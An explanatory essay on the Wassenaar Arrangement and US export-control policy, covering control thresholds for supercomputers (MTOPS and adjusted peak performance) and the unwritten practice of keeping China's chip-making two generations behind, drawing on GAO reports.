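# The Wassenaar Arrangement and the policy of keeping a technological lead through export controls

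## What the Wassenaar Arrangement controls and how

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of conventional arms and of civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments settled its main terms in December 1995. It began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna, which issues no licences. The members agree on common lists of items, and each government controls exports of those items under its own law. Members include the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India and most of Europe, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page. China is not a member.

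US officials have also long used such lists to keep a technological lead over rivals. For years they considered a lead of a couple of technology generations enough. In September 2022 they abandoned that position for advanced logic chips (which calculate) and memory chips (which store data), and called for the largest lead possible. Both policies rely on a list of items, a technical limit for most of them, and a government's decision on each licence.

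### Lists, thresholds and licences

Dual-use items are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. US law defines the term slightly more broadly, also counting uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement (Casey, 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress).

A control list describes such items by technical parameters, so that an exporter can tell whether a product needs a government licence. The Arrangement has two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for things specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition. The dual-use list has nine categories, among them materials, electronics, computers, lasers and aerospace. The entries in each category fall into the same five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and "technology", which in export control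 means the know-how for designing and making a product. Teaching someone to build a computer is therefore a separate export from selling one, and a different entry covers it.

Most entries depend on a threshold, the value of a technical parameter at which an item becomes subject to control. Computers make a good example. In the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), entry 4.A.3.b covers digital computers with an "adjusted peak performance" (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. To find the APP of a machine, an exporter takes each processor, counts the additions and multiplications it can do in one cycle on numbers at least 64 bits long, and divides by the length of the cycle. That gives a rate R. The exporter multiplies R by a weight W, which is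 0.9 for vector processors (built to work on whole rows of numbers at once) and 0.3 for all others, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

A hypothetical processor that does 1,000 such operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second has a rate of 2 teraflops. If it is not a vector processor, it counts for 0.6 WT. A machine with 116 of these processors totals 69.6 WT and stays under the threshold, but adding one more brings the total to 70.2 WT, which requires a licence. If the machine uses vector processors of the same speed, it needs a licence once it has 39 of them.

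A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers adds nothing to the performance total, however fast it is with shorter ones. The total includes processors that share memory through hardware but not separate computers on the same network, so a buyer could in principle link several machines that each fall below the threshold. A neighbouring entry makes this harder by covering equipment that links computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second per link. The threshold is much lower, at 24 WT, for software and know-how to develop or produce computers. The members gave no reason in the list, but a plausible one is that knowledge of how to make a computer doesn't wear out as the machine does.

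An exporter needs a licence for any item that crosses a control threshold, and the government may grant it, refuse it, or attach conditions such as a promise not to re-export. Governments can issue general licences, which let any exporter ship unlimited quantities of a listed item to a named group of countries. Under a 2003 understanding, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), members require a licence even for unlisted dual-use goods when an official warns the exporter that the goods may be for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

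### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Arrangement succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia restricted exports to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. CoCom was informal and largely secret. In a speech titled *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, Davis (1996), the US under secretary of state for arms control, described CoCom as a way for the West to keep its "qualitative edge on the battlefield".

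With the Soviet Union gone, the 17 CoCom members decided in November 1993 to close the committee, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists nationally while they negotiated a successor, provisionally called the "New Forum". Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and 28 governments agreed to found the new body that December. A first plenary in April 1996 ended without consensus. In July the members, by then 33, adopted the founding document, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), and began applying the new lists on 1 November. Nine more states have joined since.

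Some of the states that CoCom had worked against were now members, so the rules changed. The founders declared that the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". They aimed to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive goods anywhere. The United States still required every founding member to have a national policy against arms sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and it made bilateral deals with Russia and others to end their arms trade with Iran. But Davis conceded that Washington had failed to focus the exchange of information on unstable regions, because other members objected to "targeting" anyone. The members have never agreed on which countries are "states of concern", according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

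The larger change for any policy of keeping a lead was that members lost the veto they had under CoCom over one another's sales. A Wassenaar member has no duty to respect another's refusal. If Germany refuses a licence for an advanced machine tool, Italy may still approve the same order from the same buyer. If the tool is on one of the upper tiers of the list and the refusal came within the last three years, Italy must tell the other members within 60 days of approving an "essentially identical" transaction. Davis hoped that governments would go ahead only with sales they were prepared to defend to the others. The requirement may have some effect on a government that cares about its reputation in the group, but the notice comes after the licence. The United States was the only member to ask for notice before a transfer.

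All decisions need consensus, so one government can block any change to the lists, as Russia has done with new entries. Each government decides everything else for itself. The members did not all give the lists the same standing. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2006) records that France, Russia and Ukraine viewed the Munitions List as a reference list, meant to help select dual-use goods that could contribute to a country's own conventional munitions.

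Members also write agreed changes into national law at different speeds. They agreed a set of changes in December 2021. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American rules on dual-use exports, put four of the new controls into force in August 2022 and the rest in February 2023. The European Commission did not update the EU list to match the 2025 decisions until September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). During such delays, an item can need an export licence in one member state but not in another.

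### The tiers and the tests for listing an item

The dual-use list has a basic tier, which contains every entry, and two annexes for the more serious ones, the Sensitive List and its subset, the Very Sensitive List. The tiers differ in how closely an item must relate to military power and in how much members tell one another about trading it with non-members.

| Tier | Items that qualify | What members report |
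|---|---|---|
| Basic list | Major or key elements for making, using or improving military capabilities | Refused licences, in aggregate, twice a year |
| Sensitive List | Key elements directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities | Each refusal, within 60 days; approvals or transfers, in aggregate, twice a year |
| Very Sensitive List | Key elements essential to the most advanced conventional military capabilities | The same as for the Sensitive List; members also promise "extreme vigilance" in licensing |

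The thresholds can differ between tiers, and the members set those for the two upper tiers case by case. For example, microwave amplifier chips that work between 2.7 and 2.9 gigahertz are on the Sensitive List only if their peak output exceeds 300 watts, a higher threshold than on the basic list. Members can also move an item to a lower tier. The founders included computers among the goods they chose for closer reporting in 1996, but the Sensitive List's entry for fast digital computers has been empty since 2002. Members therefore no longer have to include supercomputer sales they license to non-members in their regular reports, and report only the sales they refuse.

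Military relevance alone does not put an item on the basic list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's selection criteria, which go back to the negotiations of 1994, add four considerations:

- whether buyers can get the item from states outside the Arrangement (foreign availability);
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether experts can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another control regime, such as the one for nuclear goods, already covers it.

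Foreign availability has the longest history of these. Congress wrote a version of it into US law in 1969, out of concern that if other suppliers ignored a control, American firms would lose sales and the buyer would still get the goods. Foreign availability also tends to loosen the lists. As a technology spreads, more makers outside the group can supply it and governments find it harder to track, so the case for the old threshold weakens. The members review the lists regularly and do remove items. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), in December 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they now judged to have no military significance.

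### Two policies for keeping a lead

None of these texts includes the aim of keeping any country a number of generations behind in technology. The criteria concern what an item can do for an army and whether governments can control it, not the technological gap between buyer and seller. Perhaps the closest they come to such an aim is the advice that licensing officials reviewing very sensitive items should consider whether a product's "technological level" suits its stated use. This tests whether the buyer is honest about that use, so a hospital that orders a computer fit for weapons design would fail regardless of its country's level of technology.

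Keeping a fixed technological lead was a US aim, and the best evidence for it comes from licences for chip-making equipment sold to China. The United States could pursue this aim within the Arrangement because each member had discretion over how it applied the controls. American negotiators could argue in Vienna for thresholds that suited the aim, and American licensing officials could apply it to sales above those thresholds. Other members could apply the same list without sharing that aim.

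Under a *sliding scale*, officials raise the permitted level of technology as the state of the art improves, so that a rival keeps advancing but stays a set distance behind. Under a *largest-lead policy*, they try to keep the rival as far behind as possible. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a sliding scale from the ordinary loosening of the lists, since thresholds rise in both cases. Officials using a sliding scale raise a threshold because the leader has moved ahead, while under the listing criteria members have grounds to raise it when control has stopped working, even if the rival has caught up.

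The size of a technological lead depends on which of four common measures one uses. The first is the number of *years* since the leader first had what the rival has now. The second is the number of *generations* between them. In chip manufacturing, a generation is one advance in the process, traditionally marked by a smaller feature size, and for processors it is one major product release. The third is the *performance ratio* between the best item on each side. The fourth is *quantity*, the total stock of chips or computing power that each side holds.

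A hypothetical example shows how the first three fit together. Suppose the best computer in the world reaches 560 WT, a rival can buy machines of up to 70 WT, and performance doubles with each new generation, every two years. The ratio is 8, which is three doublings, so the rival is three generations, or six years, behind. In general, the lag in years is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Two years later, the best machine reaches 1,120 WT. To keep the lag at six years, officials have to raise the threshold to 140 WT. If they leave it at 70 WT, the ratio grows to 16 and the lag to eight years. Keeping the threshold fixed while computers improve is therefore a policy of widening the lead, as long as the rival depends on imports and officials refuse licences for machines above the threshold.

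The same ratio or number of generations represents a different lag in years when the pace of improvement changes. If performance doubles only every three years, a ratio of 8 means a lag of nine years instead of six, and a promise to stay "two generations ahead" covers six years instead of four. Total computing power is tied even less closely to the other measures. The rival in the example can buy eight machines of 70 WT and match the raw computing power of the leader's best machine. Whether that closes the gap depends on the work, because some problems split well across many machines and others lose most of the benefit to communication between them. A threshold on each item does not limit the number of items below it, so officials who care about the total need another tool, such as a cap on quantities or a control on chipmaking equipment.

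## Supercomputers: a performance threshold that rose with the market

Before the 1990s, controls on supercomputers were fairly simple. Only a few such machines existed, American firms made almost all of them, and in 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales to third countries. Then cheap microprocessors caught up in performance, and in about ten years US officials raised their main licensing threshold from 195 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The best machines were also getting faster, so the threshold looks like a sliding scale. The documents behind the increases help show whether officials were keeping buyers a set distance behind or dropping controls they could no longer enforce.

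### The levels from 1992 to 2021

The United States decided for itself which buyers of listed computers needed an individual licence, so the performance threshold it applied to a given country could be well above the one on the CoCom list or, later, the Wassenaar list.

| Date of decision | US level | Multilateral list level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 260 MTOPS |
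| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | |
| 1998 | | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | |
| December 2000 | | 28,000 MTOPS, up from 6,500 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | |
| By 2005 | | 190,000 MTOPS |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT, in force April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT, in force September 2016 | 12.5 WT, up from 8 |
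| December 2016 | 16 WT, in force September 2017 | 16 WT |
| By 2021 | | 29 WT |
| December 2021 | | 70 WT |

The first two US figures define a "supercomputer", a class that carried extra safeguards. Those from 1996 to 2002 are the speeds above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). MTOPS and weighted teraflops (WT) do not convert at a fixed rate, because they count different operations. Wassenaar members also raised the WT level after their December 2009 meeting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The 70 WT figure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2021) and also appears in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list as amended in 2023.

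The United States could not freely set even its own control levels. In 1993 it wanted to raise the supercomputer level to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS), adopted 1,500 and stated that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, whatever the computer's speed. The second tier, which included South America and much of Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. Sales to the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically forbidden.

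### A proposal to index the threshold

Five years earlier, the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) had suggested a way to avoid deciding on each increase separately. It examined a fixed supercomputer threshold of 100 million floating-point operations per second, which experts expected desktop computers to pass that same year. The number of sites officials had to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

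The subpanel, chaired by Seymour Goodman, wanted a threshold that moved with the technology. It urged serious consideration of controlling the most powerful *n* percent of machines, as measured by standard benchmark tests. The idea came from a 1988 report. The subpanel did not propose a value for *n*, and the main panel had not necessarily accepted its views.

Such an index would keep the controlled share of machines constant, which would help the officials who had to watch them. The lag would still vary, because how many years a computer stays in the top 1 percent depends on how quickly other customers install faster ones.

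The subpanel's other proposal came closer to choosing how long the lead should be. Under a "sunset" provision, controls on a product would lapse after a set period unless an agency objected. The subpanel suggested ten years for a product costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less. For a supercomputer, this would have meant a lag of roughly a decade, however much performance changed in that time. The subpanel excluded equipment for making computer technology because it stays useful for longer and helps a country develop its own production.

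The US government kept using fixed performance thresholds and changed them by individual decisions. A 1997 law slowed this process by requiring the president to justify each increase to Congress and then wait, at first for six months and later for 60 days. If chips double in performance every 18 months, they gain about 26 percent during a six-month wait.

### Finding a level between two limits

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University to help them set new levels. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, offered a framework for testing the premises of the control and finding workable thresholds. The 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, states three premises:

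- Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers, and without them nobody can solve the problems, or can do so only in a severely degraded form.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such work.
- Fast computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

The third premise sets a lower limit on a useful threshold, because below that limit officials would be trying to license machines that they cannot keep track of. The first premise sets an upper limit, because a threshold above the speed that an important military application needs would release from control the machines that matter for that application.

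The figures appear in *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. To find the lower limit, the Stanford team considered a machine's power, its size, how easily a user could upgrade it, how many units the makers had sold, whether they sold through resellers, and the price of an entry-level system. The team reasoned that control fails about two years after a model goes on open sale, because by then the first customers are replacing their machines and the maker may not know where the old ones go.

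On this basis, the team judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control in 1995 and that those of about 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. For the upper limit, it looked at the applications that US national security programmes ran. Many were at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others were at 10,000 or more.

So 7,000 was about the lowest level officials could expect to enforce for another two years, and it was already at the edge of the first group of applications. They adopted it for civilian buyers in the third tier. The 2,000 level for military buyers is harder to explain, because it was well below the level judged controllable in the study. When GAO asked about it, officials could neither explain it nor produce any documents. It may have been the figure Washington had wanted from Japan since 1993.

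The lower limit rises with the market, but the upper limit rises only if the important applications demand more speed. A particular weapons calculation needs the same computer in 1998 as in 1995. The lower limit can therefore eventually pass the upper one, leaving no threshold that satisfies all three premises. The 1998 sequel came close to this conclusion. It found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", and found it increasingly hard to name an application that strongly met all three.

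### GAO's criticism and the Commerce Department's defence

GAO accepted that the technology was changing quickly but did not accept that the Stanford team had shown where the lower limit lay. The team had collected information from computer companies but had not empirically tested whether controls would fail. The team also called the cost of preventing leaks intolerable without estimating it. Its cut-offs were loose, with the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranging from 200 to several thousand.

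The upper limit had a different weakness. The government had asked the team to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but the team described only American uses. The study's principal author told GAO that the data needed to do more did not exist. The computer speed at which an American laboratory runs a program is weak evidence of the speed at which a Chinese laboratory would start to benefit.

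The Energy Department finished a study of that question in June 1998, two and a half years after the new levels took effect. It concluded that a new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS with the data from their May 1998 tests, and that China's nuclear programme would benefit most from fast computers, particularly under a test ban.

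GAO also disputed that the machines were available elsewhere. American subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, and the few competitors in Japan, Germany and Britain faced export controls similar to the American ones. China's own best computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS, apart from an announced 13,000 MTOPS machine that US officials could not confirm. GAO concluded that countries in the third tier could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

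*Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (Reinsch, 1998) gave the Commerce Department's answer to GAO's report the day after it came out. Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, called foreign availability a Cold War test that now made little sense. The problem was the American machines already sold around the world, which included thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. Many countries did not control re-exports, and buyers could order second-hand machines over the internet. He did not expect to stop a well-funded weapons laboratory from secretly obtaining a computer much below 10,000 MTOPS.

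Reinsch also argued that computers were "not a choke point for military production". He said American engineers had built the tanks, aircraft and missiles then in service with computers slower than 1,000 MTOPS, and that software skills, manufacturing and test data mattered more. He made exceptions for a few uses, such as precise weather forecasting and fluid dynamics. GAO asked Commerce for the research behind this view and received none beyond the Stanford study. GAO also pointed out that the Pentagon called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare.

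The evidence supports GAO's view of the study and Commerce's view of the trend. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If officials had kept the 1996 limit, they would have been licensing ordinary office computers by then. Commerce's case about weapons is weaker, because the computing power used to build the existing arsenal doesn't show how much is needed to improve warheads without testing them. The Energy Department's work is better evidence on that question, and it suggests that the risk was concentrated in China.

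The limit for China also depended on distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones, which the 1996 rules left largely to exporters. Approved licences for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and between January 1996 and September 1997 firms shipped 77 such computers to China without individual licences. In 1997 a distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military weapons research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States that November. IBM's East European subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million. Such cases supported both Commerce's claim that machines leaked and GAO's concern about the users they reached.

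Commerce also made the economic argument that exports brought in about half of American computer makers' revenue, and that the Pentagon depended on those firms for its own machines. This argument is stronger against a low worldwide limit than against a low limit for China, which took only 3 percent of US exports of computers and components in 2004.

### Clusters and the formula of 2006

A performance threshold for a single computer works only if buyers cannot assemble a faster one from permitted parts. By the mid-1990s they could. They could add processor boards to an expandable machine, which could raise a system sold without a licence at under 2,000 MTOPS to 5,000 or 6,000. They could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that divided a problem among them.

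Because buyers could upgrade a computer after export, the Stanford team proposed judging each machine by the highest speed it could reach rather than by its speed when shipped. GAO recommended that the government consider this. The agencies GAO asked had no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines beyond the permitted level.

Clusters were harder to control because every part could be an ordinary product. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already linking slower machines. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that clustering eroded control over computing power even where governments could still control individual supercomputers. Officials considered restricting fast network equipment instead, but critics replied that it was cheap and available from other countries. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the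 Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all called for an end to the use of MTOPS. The think tank said no other parameter would be adequate either.

The members replaced MTOPS in December 2005 with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the United States and Japan had proposed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained why. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips performed in large quantities for multimedia, and this could overstate their scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. It also put machines made of such chips on a par with vector supercomputers, which were more valuable for military work. APP leaves short numbers out. (The later US measure for AI chips, total processing performance, counts them again.)

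The formula weighted vector processors at 0.9 and other processors at 0.3 because vector processors come closer to their peak speed on a wide range of programs. BIS called the 0.3 a rough approximation of the other processors' relative performance.

The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) applies the formula to real machines. The Cray XT3 supercomputer used ordinary 2.6 GHz AMD processors that did two operations per cycle. The weighted total for 1,024 of them was 0.3 × 1,024 × 2.6 × 2, or about 1,600 billion operations per second (1.6 WT), more than twice the new threshold of 0.75 WT. The XT3 passed the threshold at 481 processors, and the Cray X1E, a vector machine, passed it at only 47.

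A cluster gets a much lower rating. The XT3's processors counted together because Cray had designed a special network to connect them. If a buyer puts 1,024 processors of the same speed into 256 four-processor servers and links them by Ethernet, the rules count only the fastest server. The cluster's APP is 0.3 × 4 × 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00624 WT, which is 1/256 of the XT3's, and adding more such servers would not change it. The two machines may still perform similarly on work that divides easily.

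BIS set the threshold at 0.75 WT and cited as a reason that Chinese clusters of commodity parts were already on the Top 500 list of the world's fastest computers. With APP, the members stopped trying to limit a country's total computing power and kept controls on a narrower class of machines with vector processors or proprietary networks.

### A chosen lead or the limit of control?

Officials explained the rising thresholds mostly in terms of the market. If they had been keeping China a set distance behind, one would expect them to state that distance, or at least compare each new threshold with the best American machines. The Federal Register (2002) gives "rapid technological advances" and controllability as the reasons for raising the list level to 28,000 MTOPS. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS for China and Russia reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular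 server with 32 of them reached exactly that figure. For computer software and know-how, the members chose 0.04 WT in 2005 based on the chips manufacturers expected to be making at the end of 2007. One of these, a dual-core Itanium, came to 0.0384 WT.

The timing also fits a threshold that rose with the market. In September 1998, Reinsch put the limit of control at around 10,000 MTOPS, above the threshold of 7,000 then in force. Ten months later, the administration announced a new threshold of 12,300.

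The pace of the increases is less conclusive. From January 1996 to January 2002, the US threshold for civilian buyers in China rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 15 months. If it had doubled every 18 months, the rate Reinsch gave for chips, it would have reached 112,000. The threshold therefore rose faster than chip performance, but supercomputers also gained speed by adding processors, so this alone doesn't show that the lead was shrinking. After 2005 the increases slowed, and the Wassenaar level took about two and a half years to double.

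One can estimate a lead from the thresholds after the fact. In January 2005 the fastest computer was an IBM machine of 92 teraflops. If that was its peak speed on 64-bit numbers, its rating was 27.6 WT, about 37 times the threshold that the United States proposed that April. If performance doubled every 18 months, a machine at the threshold was nearly eight years behind. This lag applies only to the best single machine that a buyer could import without a licence, and does not cover the Chinese clusters on the Top 500 list.

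Military need played some part. BIS looked at what the Defense and Energy Departments were buying before it settled on 0.75 WT, and that level kept computers like their most advanced ones under control. The Stanford team's two years on the open market is the nearest thing to a fixed distance. It resembles the two-generation rule of thumb for chip-making equipment, but the team derived it from how soon customers replace their machines. The team was estimating how long control could last and made no judgement about how far behind China should be.

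President Clinton seems to have seen little value in whatever lead remained. When he raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, he supported ending the controls on fast computers altogether, because no meaningful standard for them existed. He kept the controls because the 1997 law required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

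## Chip-making equipment for China: the practice of two generations behind

In March 2001, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a director at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency told GAO auditors that the government used export controls to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. The practice was unwritten, but the two officials gave a figure for chip-making equipment, whereas one can only infer how far behind US officials meant China to be in supercomputers.

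A chip factory puts each silicon wafer through about 250 steps. Machines lay down thin films, print circuit patterns on them with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted material and implant atoms that make parts of the silicon conduct electricity. Once a factory in China has these machines, foreign export controls do not apply to the chips it makes.

### An unwritten rule and three denials

The Export Administration Regulations, the US rulebook for dual-use exports, did not specify how far behind to keep China. The general policy was to approve licences, but officials were to refuse an item, or review it at greater length, if it would directly and significantly help China win control of the air, project power abroad, gather intelligence, or wage electronic or anti-submarine warfare. They could approve sales even to military buyers.

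When GAO circulated a draft of its report, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that the United States had a policy of keeping China two generations behind. Defense asked GAO to delete a sentence calling the objective undocumented, "because the objective does not exist". Commerce wrote that none of its policy-level officials had told GAO of such a policy. But in its detailed comments, Commerce also wrote that the government sometimes held equipment to "two generations behind state-of-the-art levels" when a sale raised national security or other concerns. It added that it had several times approved more advanced equipment for factories in China wholly owned by American companies.

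The State Department argued that actual licensing decisions disproved the existence of a policy to keep China two generations behind. It cited equipment approved for a Motorola plant in Tianjin, which GAO had visited. The licensed equipment there made chips with 0.25-micron features, when the best factories elsewhere had reached 0.13 micron. That gap is two generations, so State's example was consistent with the practice.

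GAO did not name the under secretary, but it was very probably William Reinsch, who had defended the supercomputer thresholds in 1998 and held the post until March 2001, according to the biographical entry *William Alan Reinsch*. Years later, in CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, Reinsch wrote that US policy since at least the Clinton years had been to keep the adversary "one or two generations behind". The Hinrich Foundation's *chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* similarly describes a policy that lasted nearly 30 years. The national security adviser Jake Sullivan treated it as established policy when he dropped it in 2022.

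The departments were right that no regulation contained the rule, but GAO had the better evidence that officials used it, since Commerce's own comments described it in use. It was probably a rule of thumb that licensing officers applied to some buyers and waived for others. Exporters could not look it up, and American equipment makers complained to GAO that they could not tell why officials approved one sale and rejected another.

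### How far behind China was

GAO measured the gap by feature size, the size of the smallest components on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Each new generation cuts it by about 28 percent. If China's best factories make features of size C and American ones make features of size U, the number of generations between them is therefore

n = log(C ÷ U) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.72)

For 1986, GAO gives 5 microns for China and 1 micron for the United States, so n is 4.9. This agrees with the industry experts who told GAO that China was five generations behind at the time. The last column below gives n for GAO's other figures, including those from its 2008 follow-up report.

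| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Generations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 (65 nanometres) | 0.045 (45 nanometres) | 1.1 |

GAO wrote in 2002 that the gap had narrowed since 1986, from between seven and ten years to two or less. By GAO's own figures, the gap first widened, and China did all its catching up after 1994. It advanced about eight and a half generations in seven years, while the United States advanced three. From 2001 to 2008 both advanced about three. The gap settled at one generation, but it should have settled at two or more if the practice had worked as the two officials described it.

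The Defense Department disputed the figure for 2001, citing a November 2001 press release that put Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the most advanced chip maker in China, at only 0.25 micron. GAO kept its figure of 0.18 micron, which came from the company's president. With 0.25 micron, the formula gives a gap of 2.0 generations, exactly what the practice was meant to maintain. There was also disagreement about the state of the art in 2001, which an expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put at 0.18 micron. On that view, and by GAO's figure for SMIC, there was no gap. Officials who wanted to apply a two-generation rule would first have had to choose among these numbers, and they had no written guidance on how to do so.

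Feature size also describes only the best factory, and measured by quantity, China's industry lagged much further than the table suggests. The Defense Department noted that the new SMIC, Motorola and Grace Semiconductor plants had no significant production in 2001. About 87 percent of Chinese demand was for chips of 0.6 micron or coarser. In 2006, by an industry estimate, 82 percent of China's capacity was still four to seven generations behind, and only about 7 percent of the chips it made were within one generation of the leaders.

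It is also unclear what the two-generation gap was supposed to protect. The F-22 fighter, then in pre-production testing, relied on an Intel processor with 0.8 micron features, at least four generations older than what GAO thought China could make. Weapons designers tend to use old chips because weapons take so long to develop. A Chinese factory two generations behind was already more than capable of making such chips. The defence experts GAO consulted said China's difficulty was in making complex systems work together.

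The Defense Department gave two accounts of the military risk. In comments dated 17 January 2002, it asked GAO to delete the claim that better chip factories had helped China develop more capable weapons, citing a lack of evidence. That same day, the deputy under secretary who had signed the covering letter told a congressional commission on China that a cutting-edge chip industry would support the country's military modernisation. One can reconcile these accounts, because the comments concerned benefits China had already received and the testimony mostly concerned future ones. But if the department was worried about future benefits, it had a reason to study them, and it had not done so.

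### Why the gap closed

Foreign companies brought most of the technology. Five of China's eight newest large chip factories were joint ventures with firms such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors wholly owned the other three. China offered them free land and low taxes. Much of this investment came after 1995, which fits the timing in the table. The loss of the American veto over allies' sales when CoCom closed in 1994 also fits, and the figures are not enough to separate the two influences.

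The Wassenaar list covered chip-making equipment. Its threshold at the time was 0.50 micron (members later set a much finer one for lithography machines), so tools for smaller features needed a licence. But GAO found that American, European and Japanese authorities all licensed exports to China of tools at least two generations beyond the threshold (0.25 micron or finer). Companies from all three places had also sold equipment that let Chinese factories come within two generations of the leaders, so the United States did not consistently follow its own practice of keeping China two generations behind.

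Other members had no reason to refuse sales to China. According to GAO, the United States was the only member that saw China's purchases of chip-making equipment as a threat, and Commerce agreed with that statement in its comments. Reinsch had told senators much the same at a hearing in April 2000, printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000). The other big producers, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, had told Washington they would sell to China even if the United States would not. Japan had approved a joint venture with the most advanced equipment under China's Project 909 while Washington was still debating whether to let American companies apply for a licence.

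American officials seldom refused licences to export chip-making equipment or materials to China. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, they reviewed applications worth nearly $1.6 billion. By value, they refused 0.4 percent of the equipment and 0.5 percent of the materials, a total of between $6 million and $8 million.

Officials look less lenient when applications are counted by number rather than value. They approved 64.6 percent of equipment applications and returned 26.1 percent without action, usually because the applicant had not answered a request for information. The remaining 9 percent or so were presumably refused. The refusal rate by value was only 0.4 percent, which suggests that officials turned down small orders, such as single machines for research institutes, and approved the large factory orders. Neither refusal rate includes sales that companies never applied for because they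 expected a refusal.

### The Emcore and Aixtron sale

One of those small orders came from the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, which wanted a machine for metal organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). This process grows thin crystal layers from gases for use in compound semiconductors, chips made of materials such as gallium arsenide instead of silicon. Such chips are used in mobile phones as well as missiles and satellites. Emcore, a New Jersey company, applied for a licence to sell the machine. The US government refused it on 9 May 1998 because it feared that the institute would divert the machine to military use.

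The institute then bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a company in Aachen, and Emcore lost a sale worth millions of dollars. Washington made a formal diplomatic protest to Germany, one of several on the issue, but the institute still got its equipment.

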